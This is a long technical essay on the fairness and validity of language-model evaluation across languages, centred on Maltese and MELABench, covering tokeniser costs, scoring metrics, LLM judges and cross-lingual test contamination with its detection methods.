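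The choice between translating questions and writing them natively often depends on cost. In the October 2026 audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of the dataset-language pairs were translations from English and 36% were native. Europe and East Asia depended most on translation. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest native share because researchers built datasets specifically for African languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe a trade-off between breadth and validity, since the datasets with the most languages were also the most translated and the least suited to local culture.

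Whether native or parallel questions are better depends on the claim. Someone choosing a model for a Maltese government office should give more weight to native questions, because they don't need to know how the model would do on the same questions in Estonian. A developer who claims that a model is as good in Maltese as in English needs parallel questions that depend little on culture, and evidence that the questions are equally hard in both languages.

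### Human baselines

One way to get that evidence is to give the questions to people. If Italian and Maltese speakers are equally good at reading their own languages, the gap between their scores is an estimate of $\delta$. Suppose Italians score 95% and Maltese speakers 92%. That is a gap of 0.50 in log-odds, which would account for nearly all of the 0.54 gap between the model's 80% and 70%.

Moskvina and colleagues collected such baselines in all 12 of their languages. Linguists adapted 40 English puzzles into their native languages, keeping them as close to the original as grammar allowed. For example, the Russian version has "was saved" in place of "was helped", because the Russian verb for "help" has no passive. Forty native speakers of each language answered every question three times, and so did three models from 2024 and early 2025, in 40 separate runs per language. The table shows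 estimated accuracy in seven of the languages:

| Language | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Grok-3 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People did significantly better than the models in every language, except that GPT-4o matched them in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 matched them in Italian. English was GPT-4o's sixth-best language and DeepSeek-V3's eighth-best. Moskvina and colleagues conclude that models did systematically better in several Romance languages than in English. That is true of Spanish and Italian for these two models, and of Catalan for GPT-4o. Grok-3 did about equally well in Spanish, Italian, Russian, English and Dutch.

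It is unclear why the models did so well in Spanish. The researchers found that accuracy rose more with a language's similarity to Spanish than with its similarity to English, but they chose Spanish for this analysis because the models' scores in it were so high, which partly explains the result. They suggest that tokenisers may suit some languages better than others. The Spanish questions may also have been easier for the models, since Spanish puts *a* before a person who is the object of a verb, much as Maltese uses *lil*. This clue made little difference to people, as Spanish speakers scored only one point higher than English speakers, but people were already so close to 100% that they had little room to improve.

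Relative to the native-speaker baselines, GPT-4o was considerably weaker in Russian than in English, even though it scored 81% in Russian and 82% in English. Russian speakers did better than English speakers, which suggests that the Russian questions were slightly easier. The odds of a correct answer were 3.6 times as high for native speakers as for GPT-4o in English, and 8.9 times as high in Russian.

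This correction assumes that the groups were equally able and careful. The participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for studies, whose Russian users may differ from its English users in education or patience. When nearly everyone answers correctly, a few careless people can change the odds a great deal. The correction also assumes that a change in wording affects people and models equally. Native speakers may read past a clumsy phrase that confuses a model, and a model may benefit from an English-like phrase that people find odd. A baseline also cannot make a question about American law relevant to people in Malta.

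For small languages, it may also be difficult to find enough qualified speakers, which is why Taguchi and colleagues used one judge per language. Malta has an advantage because most Maltese speakers also know English. Each participant could answer half the questions in Maltese and half in English, with the halves swapped for other participants. This would remove differences between national groups, but not differences in how well each person reads the two languages. Many Maltese speakers prefer English for formal writing, so they might do worse on a formal Maltese text even if the translation were perfect.

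## Whether the testing conditions and scoring are the same

Even when the Italian and Maltese versions of a question are equally hard, each step of the testing can favour one language over the other. The tester adds instructions to the question, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, the model answers within a token limit, and a program or another model marks the answer.

### The language of the instructions

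In MELABench's main tests, the text is in Maltese, but the instruction around it, such as "Is the sentiment positive or negative?", is in English. When Micallef and Borg switched to Maltese instructions, scores generally fell, even for models tuned on Maltese data. The drop affected most discriminative tasks and was larger when the prompt included a solved example. Without an example, base models whose listed training languages don't include Maltese scored higher with Maltese instructions on sentiment and FLORES translation, but most of that gain disappeared when the prompt included one.

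Each task had only one English wording and one Maltese translation, so the effect of the language is hard to separate from the effect of the wording. The Maltese template for Belebele also kept the English heading "Choices". Testing several wordings in each language, all written by native speakers, would show how much of the drop in performance came from Maltese itself.

Other studies got better results with the test's own language than with English, but they changed more than the instruction. *CulturALL* (2026) reports 36.40% accuracy with prompts translated into English, 8.08% lower than with the original native-language prompts. The whole question was translated, so it may have lost cultural detail that the model needed. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) varied the language of six solved examples. In low-resource languages, examples in the language of the test worked better than English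 ones, and better than examples in a mixture of languages in 22 of 24 comparisons. A tester who wants the highest Maltese score might therefore combine an English instruction with Maltese examples.

The highest score may not be the fair one. Suppose a model scores 70 with English instructions and 60 with Maltese ones. Someone who types in Maltese will get something closer to 60, but a company that builds a product on the model can add English instructions behind the scenes and get 70. A developer who publishes only the 70 hides how much worse the model does for people who use it directly in Maltese, so it is better to report both scores. The tester should also use separate validation questions to choose the best wording for the instructions, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

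Whether the prompt includes examples matters more for comparing models than for comparing languages. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, gave seven models the SIB-200 topic test in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech. Adding one example per topic raised Nemotron Super 3's score in all four languages, by an average of 10.5 points, and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's in all four, by an average of 8.4.

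### What a passage costs in tokens

Ovcharov also ran six tokenisers over the same SIB-200 texts in all 24 official EU languages and Ukrainian. English averaged 1.23 tokens per word. Maltese averaged 3.10, the highest of the 25 languages, and ranged from 2.61 to 3.39 depending on the tokeniser.

Dividing 3.10 by 1.23 gives 2.5, but that is the ratio per word. The ratio for a whole passage also depends on how many words each language uses:

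$$\frac{N_{\text{Maltese}}}{N_{\text{English}}} = \frac{F_{\text{Maltese}}}{F_{\text{English}}} \times \frac{W_{\text{Maltese}}}{W_{\text{English}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $F$ the tokens per word and $W$ the number of words. Maltese joins its article to the noun, so "the car" is two words and *il-karozza* is one. Suppose an English news story has 400 words and its Maltese translation 340. The English version takes 492 tokens and the Maltese one 1,054, which is 2.1 times as many.

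At a fixed price per token, the Maltese story costs 2.1 times as much to process. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once has room for 260 such stories in English but only 121 in Maltese. If a tester limits summaries to 200 tokens, a 100-word English summary fits at 123 tokens, but an equivalent 85-word Maltese summary needs 264. The Maltese summary would stop about three-quarters of the way through and score badly, however good the Maltese was. A fair limit would allow the same amount of content in each language, or be high enough that no answer reaches it.

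Some prompts in MELABench appear to have been truncated. On EUR-Lex-Sum, its test with very long legal documents, Aya-101 scored 7.7 both with and without an example in the prompt, and mT0-XXL scored 3.2 both times. Micallef and Borg attribute such unchanged results to truncated inputs. If the program cut the start of the prompt, the model may never have received the example.

The penalty is much larger in some other languages. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, tested the tokeniser OpenAI used for GPT-5 on 19 African languages and found that they needed a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, counted tokens for whole sentences with the same tokeniser, which they describe as the one in OpenAI's current models.

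| Language | Tokens relative to English | Compared by | Tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.4 | Word | Mean of six |
| Maltese | 2.5 | Word | Mean of six |
| Hindi | 1.6 | Sentence | OpenAI |
| Marathi | 1.8 | Sentence | OpenAI |
| Amharic | 7.4 | Word | OpenAI |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 8.9 | Word | OpenAI |
| Santali in Ol Chiki script | 13.7 | Sentence | OpenAI |

Somide treats the ratio of tokens per word as a measure of how many extra tokens a language needs to express the same meaning. This probably overstates the extra tokens needed in languages such as Zulu, where one long word can express what takes several words in English. Somide acknowledges that word counts are unreliable for such languages and also reports characters per token.

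Better tokenisers can reduce the gap. Somide's average penalty was 3.31 on GPT-4's older tokeniser and 2.38 on the one for Google's Gemma 4. But a fixed vocabulary size forces a trade-off between languages. Arimbur and colleagues built a tokeniser that beat OpenAI's in 160 of 204 languages at the same vocabulary size. They then trained a variant with three times as much text in the 44 languages where it still lost. The variant beat OpenAI's in 33 more languages but no longer did so in eight others, including Greek, Polish and Swedish. Another of their tokenisers beat OpenAI's in 203 languages, but its vocabulary was more than twice as large. They measured only the length of the tokenised text and did not test a language model trained with these tokenisers.

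It is less clear that splitting words into more tokens makes a model's answers worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that token counts and accuracy vary together, but cautions that languages with inefficient tokenisation also tend to have less or poorer training data. On a Ukrainian grammar test, Ovcharov found a weak correlation of −0.43 across seven models, which could easily be due to chance.

### Getting an answer out of the model

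For its discriminative tasks, MELABench uses label likelihood, which takes the permitted label with the highest probability under the model as the answer. The answer is therefore always valid, even if the model would have produced nonsense when generating text freely.

Likelihood can still treat languages differently, because a label may be one token in English and several in Maltese. Suppose a model splits *pożittiv* into *po* and *żittiv*, and *negattiv* into *neg* and *attiv*, and assigns these invented probabilities:

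| Label | First piece | Second piece, given the first | Whole label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pożittiv* | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| *negattiv* | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |

The model gives "positive" a higher total probability, but splits it between spellings with *ż* and plain *z*, so the program records "negative". Single-token English labels would avoid this problem. If MELABench's Maltese templates also used Maltese labels, split spellings could explain part of the drop in scores.

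The two tests in which a text can have several topics are lenient in another way. The program looks up how many topics the correct answer has and takes that many of the model's most probable labels, so the model never has to decide how many topics apply, although it would in real use.

The alternative is to let the model write its answer and have a program search the text for a label. This is closer to what a user sees, but the search has to work equally well in every language. Ovcharov asked models to reply with an English topic name, but some replied in Ukrainian, so the program needed a list of Ukrainian equivalents to avoid marking correct answers wrong.

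A model can also score badly on written output for reasons unrelated to its language ability. In MELABench, EuroLLM Instruct 9B had the best one-shot score of any open model on FLORES translation (68.7), but it scored 0.0 without an example, as did Gemma 2 Instruct 9B. Even text in the wrong language usually earns a few ChrF points, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the output was empty. One possible cause is that the model began its answer with a line break, which the testing program treated as the end of the answer.

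### What the GPT-4o test can support

Micallef and Borg could not test GPT-4o on the discriminative tasks because they had no access to its label likelihoods. Scoring these tasks requires the probability of every label, but interfaces to closed models return at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They could have asked GPT-4o to write its choice instead, but the result would not have been comparable with the open models' scores.

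They also left out EUR-Lex-Sum because its long documents exceeded their usage quota. To limit costs, they used 100 items from each of the four remaining generative tasks. The scores below are ChrF, except for headlines, which use Rouge-L.

| Task | English instructions, no example | Maltese instructions, no example | English instructions, one example | Maltese instructions, one example | Fine-tuned mT5-Small |
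|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-100 | 69.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 75.9 |
| FLORES-200 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 74.5 | – |
| WebNLG | 61.8 | 56.0 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 31.6 |
| News Headlines | 26.6 | 27.2 | 25.9 | 24.7 | 28.1 |

If scores for single items have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, an average over 100 items has a margin of error of about 3.9 points. GPT-4o's 30-point lead over the fine-tuned model on WebNLG is far too large to be chance, though that model was trained on noisy translations. GPT-4o's deficit on OPUS-100 and its lead of nearly six points over EuroLLM on FLORES are probably real too. The difference on headlines is too small to interpret.

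The results for instruction language are less certain. Without an example, GPT-4o scored almost six points lower on two tasks when the instructions were in Maltese. With one example, its loss nearly vanished on WebNLG and shrank on OPUS-100, while the open models' losses grew. The test is good evidence that GPT-4o could write Maltese in 2024, but it provides no evidence of how well the model classified Maltese texts or answered questions about them.

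### Scores based on a reference answer

The same mistake can lower a score more in one language than in another. If the reference is *they wrote to us* and a model writes *he wrote to us*, three of the four words match. In Maltese, the phrase is one word, *kitbulna*, and the same mistake produces *kitbilna*. No words match, so a word-overlap score is zero.

ChrF compares characters, so it gives the Maltese answer partial credit. The two forms share seven of eight letters, five of seven pairs, three of six triples and one of five sequences of four. Averaged over lengths of one to six characters, the Maltese answer scores about 38 out of 100 and the English answer about 67. ChrF therefore reduces the penalty for rich morphology without removing it, and equal ChrF scores in Maltese and English don't show equal quality. The gap would be smaller in longer texts, where most words are right.

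The choice of metric can also change which model ranks first. MELABench reports both ChrF and BLEU, an older score based on matching sequences of whole words. On FLORES without an example, Llama 3 Instruct 8B beats Salamandra Instruct 7B 8.8 to 5.5 on BLEU, but Salamandra leads 41.6 to 39.9 on ChrF. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* warns that BLEU, Rouge and exact matching can be poor measures for languages with rich morphology or variable spelling, where a valid answer may look quite different from the reference. The same objection applies to MELABench's two summarisation tasks, which use a Rouge score.

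Scoring methods treat an answer in the wrong language very differently. Label likelihood can't detect the problem because the model writes nothing. Overlap scores penalise the answer heavily, but if the reference is *Mario kiteb ittra*, the Italian *Mario ha scritto una lettera* still earns credit for the name and some shared letters. A human marker might give most of the points for content, as in the Kazakh and Mongolian study, where such answers lost only their fluency points.

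A tester could use a language identification program to report how often a model answered in the wrong language, separately from the quality of its other answers. The tester would also need to check the program, because it could misidentify the language of a short Maltese sentence with many Italian and English words.

### Language models as judges

Some tasks have no single reference answer. If a Maltese speaker asks for a letter to the local council about a broken street light, hundreds of different letters would be acceptable. Overlap with one sample letter is a poor measure of quality, and paying speakers to read every model's output is expensive. Many researchers therefore use a language model as a judge. They give it the request, the answer and a marking scheme and ask for a score, or show it two answers and ask which is better.

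The difficulty is that a judge with weak Maltese may not notice bad Maltese. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 review, examined 33 papers that used such judges. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human judgments or known correct answers in at least one language. The review's record of each paper shows how far those checks extended:

| Where researchers checked the judge | Papers |
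|---|---|
| All the languages in which they used it | 15 |
| Some of those languages | 3 |
| English only | 2 |
| Languages not specified | 3 |
| No such check | 10 |

Fewer than half the papers (15) checked the judge in every language where they used it, and some of these reported one combined figure for all the languages. Three papers judged answers in low-resource languages without checking the judge in any language. One of the three used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage.

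Agreement between GPT-4 and people varies by language where researchers have measured it. The review describes a 2024 study by Watts and colleagues that compared their judgments in ten Indian languages. Average agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.49 when they chose between two answers and 0.31 when they scored answers one at a time, where agreement was notably lower in Bengali and Odia. The model rankings based on the pairwise choices still put 88% of model pairs in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.76). Averaging over many answers cancels random errors, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently too generous in one language. Another study in the review found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. This would inflate models' scores in the languages where they are likely to be weak.

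*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares the judges' scores with native speakers' on each criterion for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and only 0.16 for correct use of Bashkir, and the last of these was not statistically significant. The judges' average scores for the models also covered a narrower range, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for native speakers. On correct use of Bashkir, the judges ranked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, above the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers did the reverse.

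A judge may also favour English. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), between 10% and 14% of verdicts changed when only the language changed, despite instructions not to favour any language. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes exploratory checks in which English answers to Spanish health questions often scored higher than Spanish ones. The marking schemes were in English, and translating them into Spanish raised the average mark for Spanish answers.

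This seems to conflict with evidence that judges work well with English instructions. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* found that judges did consistently better with English instructions than with fully translated ones, in tests that included Spanish and Basque. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), translating the instructions into 22 languages barely changed how accurately a judge called Jev recognised correct answers (89.39% in English and 89.21% in translation). But those studies measured accuracy, while the Spanish checks measured how generous the marks were, so a translated marking scheme could raise every Spanish mark without making the judge better at telling good answers from bad.

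These problems make an unchecked judge a poor basis for comparing languages, but a modest number of human marks can correct its average. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 Maltese letters and gives them an average of 4.1 out of 5. Maltese speakers then mark a random 100 of the same letters, and the judge's marks for those 100 are on average 0.6 points higher than theirs. The corrected average is 3.5, and if the differences have a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error is about 0.2. A comparison with English needs the same check on English letters, because the judge's error may differ between languages. If it marks Maltese 0.6 points too high and English 0.1 points too high, the uncorrected comparison favours Maltese by half a point.

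## Test contamination across languages

Test contamination is the presence of test items, or translations of them, in a model's training data. Careful translation and marking can't make a score valid if the model trained on the questions. Contamination differs from exposure, which is training on text in the language. A model that trained on thousands of Maltese news stories but no test questions has exposure to Maltese without contamination. If a model trained on the English version of Belebele but on no Maltese, there is contamination without exposure to Maltese, and the model's score on the Maltese version could be too high.

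All the datasets in MELABench are public, so Micallef and Borg think it likely that some models scored well because they had trained on the test data. This can happen by accident when a developer crawls the web, or on purpose when a developer uses a dataset for instruction tuning.

### Training on the sources of a test

Suppose a developer trains a model on every English page of Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, the sites behind FLORES. The model has then read the sentences that three of the Maltese tests are based on, but none of the answers:

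| Maltese test | What the source pages contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 translation | The English sentence | The Maltese translation |
| SIB-200 | The English sentence | The topic label |
| Belebele | The English passage | The questions and answers |
| News Headlines | The Maltese article and its headline | Nothing |

Partial contamination, where the training data contains only the source text of a translation test item or only its translation, probably matters little. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, added translation test items to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Adding the source text and translation together raised the larger model's BLEU score by up to 30 points. Adding only one of them generally had a smaller and less consistent effect.

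The last row of the table is more serious. If a model's training data includes the Maltese news sites used to build News Headlines, it contains the complete items, each article with its headline, even if the developer never downloaded the dataset. The developer also has a strong reason to include these pages, because they are good Maltese text.

BLOOMZ and mT0 are examples of partial contamination. Their instruction data included FLORES translations, though Maltese was not one of the tuning languages. They may therefore have been trained on many of Belebele's passages in other languages, but not on its questions, which appeared a year later. BLOOMZ still scored no higher than 32.9% on the Maltese version, so familiarity with the passages evidently did not help much. The dates also rule out leaked questions as an explanation for mT0's 81.7%.

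### How a leak crosses languages

The best-known demonstration is from 2024. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, machine-translated three English multiple-choice tests into seven languages. They trained two models on the translations, one test and one language at a time, with 36 passes through the text. Then they gave the models the English originals. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

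| Test | No leak | Trained on the English test | Lowest score after training on a translation | Highest score after training on a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 98.0% | 65.3% (German) | 80.6% (Spanish) |
| MathQA | 42.0% | 97.8% | 81.7% (Korean) | 95.1% (French) |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.8% | 91.6% | 46.2% (Korean) | 79.9% (Italian) |

The model had learned answers in one language and used them in another. Some ARC-Challenge scores fell, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translations. On MMLU, answers learned in French, Italian and Spanish carried over to English better than those learned in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The experiment shows that leaks can cross languages, but because the model made 36 passes over the test data, it probably overstates the effect of a test that appears once or twice in a web crawl.

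*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, an audit of 51 benchmarks by Uppadhyay and colleagues, reverses the direction of Yao and colleagues' experiment. It says that leaked English tests inflated scores on translations, but the experiment was about leaked translations inflating scores in English. The effect of English leaks matters more for Maltese, since most leaked tests are in English, but there is less evidence for it. Yao and colleagues did test LLaMA3-8B on MMLU in several languages after each kind of training, and the version trained on the English test averaged 52.0%, the second-lowest result of the group.

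In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) repeated the main experiment with Arabic. They fine-tuned four models on English data plus none, 10%, 50% or all of the Arabic translation of a test. English MMLU scores rose with every increase, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Some of the gain may have come from practice with multiple-choice questions, because no model was trained on Arabic questions from outside the test for comparison. Scores on XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a given passage, did not rise consistently.

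Translation tests leak differently, because the answer is a text in a particular language. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ translate FLORES sentences between 15 languages. It scored between 40 and 90 BLEU translating into eight of them, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, its translations from English into those three languages scored close to zero, so it had memorised the FLORES translations without learning to translate.

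BLOOMZ also reproduced the memorised text when translating from languages it had never trained on. From Ewe and Maori, it scored above 10 BLEU into a few languages, higher than Llama 3.1, which has no reported training on FLORES. Its translations into Ewe or Maori scored about zero. Leaked English FLORES sentences could likewise inflate scores for translating Maltese into English, but they would have little effect on scores in MELABench's translation tests, which run from English into Maltese.

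### Searching the training data

A developer with access to the training data can search it for test items. For GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI removed passages that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. Matches can be false alarms, for instance when a test based on Wikipedia and a training document quote the same line from a book. A translated item, however, shares almost no words with the original. *FLUX* (2026) screened 62 million documents against nine English tests and removed 243, but this would have missed a Maltese translation of an MMLU question.

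Searching the training data in every language works better. For *Goldfish* (2024), a family of small single-language models, researchers searched each training corpus for the first ten tokens of every FLORES sentence in that language. They found no matches in 72% of 204 languages and fewer than ten matching sentences in 98%. But there were 371 matches in Central Kanuri and 7,155 in Samoan, more than three for every sentence in the test. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), which uses the same kind of training data, excludes Samoan from its analysis for this reason.

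Leaks in low-resource languages can also do more damage. Developers often train on scarce text many times, as Google did with mT5's Yoruba text, and this repeats any leaked test items.

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One method compares the probability a model assigns to a test's items in their published order and in shuffled orders. A model that has memorised the test file should assign the published order a higher probability. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) applied this check to seven models and seven datasets. It flagged 45 of the 49 combinations, including all seven models on FLORES.

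The check assumes that the order of the items is arbitrary. FLORES has several sentences from each article, which made it possible to build Belebele's passages from them. If those sentences stayed in sequence, the published order would be easier for a model to predict than a shuffled one, even if the model had never seen the test. The check also seems to miss translated leaks. Yao and colleagues applied it to 42 models that they had trained on translated tests, and it flagged one, compared with about two expected by chance.

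### STAMP

For their audit, Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open models with two newer methods. The first is STAMP, which Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, designed for people about to publish a dataset. It has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every item several times. Each version has its own watermark, a slight bias in word choice set by a secret key.
2. The dataset's makers publish one version and keep the other $m$ private.
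3. They later measure a model's perplexity on each version, which is lower the better the model predicts the text. For item $i$, they calculate

$$d_i = \text{PPL}(\text{public}_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(\text{private}_{ij}).$$

4. If the average of $d_i$ is clearly below zero, the model finds the published wording easier than equivalent wordings, which suggests that it trained on it.

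In a trial with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method detected four tests that each appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it.

Uppadhyay and colleagues had to adapt STAMP because their nine datasets were already public. They compared the original items with nine paraphrases by Qwen-3.5 397B. Rastogi and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison because models tend to assign lower perplexity to machine-written text than to human writing, even without a leak. They also say STAMP cannot be applied to content that is already published.

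The audit counts a model-language pair as contaminated on a dataset if the result is significant at the 5% level, so it should flag about 5% of clean pairs by chance.

| Dataset | Task | Pairs flagged | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (2019) | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 1 |
| MGSM (2022) | School arithmetic | 35 of 77 (45.5%) | 4 |
| AfriMGSM (2024) | School arithmetic in African languages | 26 of 124 (21.0%) | 6 |
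| Global MMLU (2024) | Exam knowledge | 5 of 292 (1.7%) | 15 |
| FLORES (2021) | Translation | 15 of 1,252 (1.2%) | 63 |
| Four others | Exam knowledge | 8 of 552 (1.4%) | 28 |
| All nine | | 108 of 2,325 (4.6%) | 116 |

The overall rate of 4.6% is not evidence of contamination, since chance alone would produce a slightly higher one. The results for the first three datasets are much too high to be due to chance, and clumsy paraphrases are also unlikely to explain them fully. On PAWS-X, all seven models were given the same paraphrases, yet three were flagged in all four languages and two in only one.

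In the other six datasets, the test has the opposite problem and flags too few pairs. It flagged only 28 of 2,096, or 1.3%, well below the 5% that chance should produce. The preference for machine-written text is a plausible cause, because it would make human originals look less familiar. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that these datasets are clean.

Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that older and better-known datasets are at greater risk of contamination. That is probably right, but their comparison exaggerates the pattern because some of the models are older than some of the datasets. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before four of the nine datasets existed.

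The two FLORES results, 1.2% and seven out of seven, measure different things, although they look contradictory. Ahuja and colleagues pooled all the languages and gave each model one verdict, so a leak in a few languages could have been enough for a positive result. STAMP gives a separate verdict for each language. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier method being a search for overlapping text, but it was the item-order check. STAMP also detects only the wording it tests, so it would probably not flag the Maltese version of a test that a model had memorised in English.

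### The Data Contamination Quiz

The second method, from *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), tests whether a model can pick out a test item from near-copies of it. If the original sentence is "The storm destroyed the old bridge", the near-copies might replace "destroyed" with "wrecked" or "old" with "ancient". A model that picks the originals more often than chance may have memorised them.

Models often favour an option because of its position, such as the first. The quiz therefore starts with a round with only four near-copies and "none of these", to find the positions that the model rarely picks. The original then goes into those positions. With five options, the chance rate is 20%. Uppadhyay and colleagues used 100 items for each dataset and language, and reported the model's best result across positions, which raises the rates.

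The average recognition rate was 32.6% for PAWS-X and 30.9% for MGSM. The other six datasets in the quiz ranged from 14.7% to 21.7%, close to chance. PAWS-X and MGSM are thus the two worst cases in both the quiz and STAMP, although the numbers measure different things. A recognition rate of 32.6% doesn't mean that a third of the dataset leaked.

Results for a single model are much less reliable. The quiz names the dataset in its prompt, and the English parts of MGSM and AfriMGSM contain the same problems. When Uppadhyay and colleagues changed only the dataset name for 100 of these problems, the recognition rate changed by one percentage point for Aya Expanse 8B and by 23 for Gemma 3 12B. The average change was 9.7 points, nearly as large as the gap between the recognition rate on MGSM and chance.

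### Why detection is weakest where it matters most

Both methods need a language model to write good paraphrases or near-copies, and models write worse in languages with little data. In the quiz, the near-copies of English Global MMLU questions differed from the originals by 48.1% on average, while those of Amharic AfriMGSM questions differed by only 5.8%. A model can hardly tell such similar options apart, even if it has memorised the original. Spelling mistakes in the near-copies, by contrast, make the original easy to spot.

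Recognition was higher in English than in other languages on all five datasets that included both. On AfriMGSM, it averaged 45.7% in English and 15.3% in the African languages. English tests may have leaked into training data more, but the quiz would probably produce a similar gap even if they had not.

Small tests are another obstacle. Rastogi and colleagues got consistently clear results with 600 items, but at least four of MELABench's 11 test sets are smaller than that.

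Yao and colleagues' method can detect translated leaks, but it needs a model that does well on the test. It replaces the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the question, and LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU rose from 63.8% to 90.1%. A model that has only memorised answers does worse, because every option is now an answer it may have memorised. After training on the Spanish translation, the same model scored 80.6% on the original test and 62.8% on the modified one.

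They also flagged Phi-2, a small model, as possibly contaminated because its MMLU score rose by only 1.2 points when the options were made easier. But Phi-2 had originally scored 23.8%, about what guessing would give, and a model that guesses gains nothing from easier options. Many models score at chance in Maltese, so this method would wrongly flag them too.

A leak also does more harm to evaluation in a small language. If a model has trained on one Hindi test, a researcher can turn to many others. Between 22% and 36% of the languages in the audit have only one dataset, and if that leaks, researchers have no other score to check whether the model knows the language. Tan and colleagues needed Tamil's other translation tests to show that BLOOMZ could not translate into Tamil. Maltese has more than one test, but a leak of the Maltese FLORES text would affect three of MELABench's tests.

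### Remedies

Private test sets offer the best protection against contamination. Their makers keep the questions secret and run other people's models on them. But outsiders then can't check for mistranslations or wrong answers, which are common in low-resource languages. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers. And someone has to maintain the service for years, which is hard for a small research group.

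Encrypting a test takes almost no effort. The makers publish it as an encrypted file with the password beside it, so that researchers can read the questions but web crawlers can't. This prevents accidental training on the test but not deliberate training, and it stops working once a single user posts a readable copy. It also doesn't help with a test like News Headlines, whose questions and answers are already on the web.

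A model can't have seen fresh test items, because they are newer than its training data, but they don't stay fresh for long. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), most public tests end up in the common collections of training data, which are updated every few months. Templates, like those for arithmetic problems in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, can produce new versions of items indefinitely, but only for tasks with a regular structure.

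New test items can also reveal earlier contamination. Tan and colleagues replaced the names in FLORES sentences, and BLOOMZ's score fell by 10 to 20 BLEU. But Llama's score also fell by about 10, because they still compared the translations with references that contained the old names. *Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by rewriting the references as well. GPT-5.5 adapted 200 FLORES sentences to 27 combinations of language and place, and for each place, a person who had lived there checked the results. Then 32 open models translated the original and adapted sentences into English.

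The average model lost only 0.5 BLEU on the new sentences, and the rankings barely changed. Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X-PPO-7B lost far more, 8.9 and 9.7 BLEU respectively. Neither put the original FLORES words into its new translations much more often than other models did, so Chen and colleagues found no direct evidence of memorised text. The two models may have adapted to the style of FLORES, or may be unusually bad with local names.

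*Cultivar* has no Maltese version, but one would take little time to make, since each set of 200 sentences took its annotator between four and 12 hours. The makers of a Maltese version could keep half the sentences private and publish the rest in encrypted form. To test for leaked Maltese translations, they would need to extend the method to translation into Maltese, because *Cultivar* tests only translation into English.
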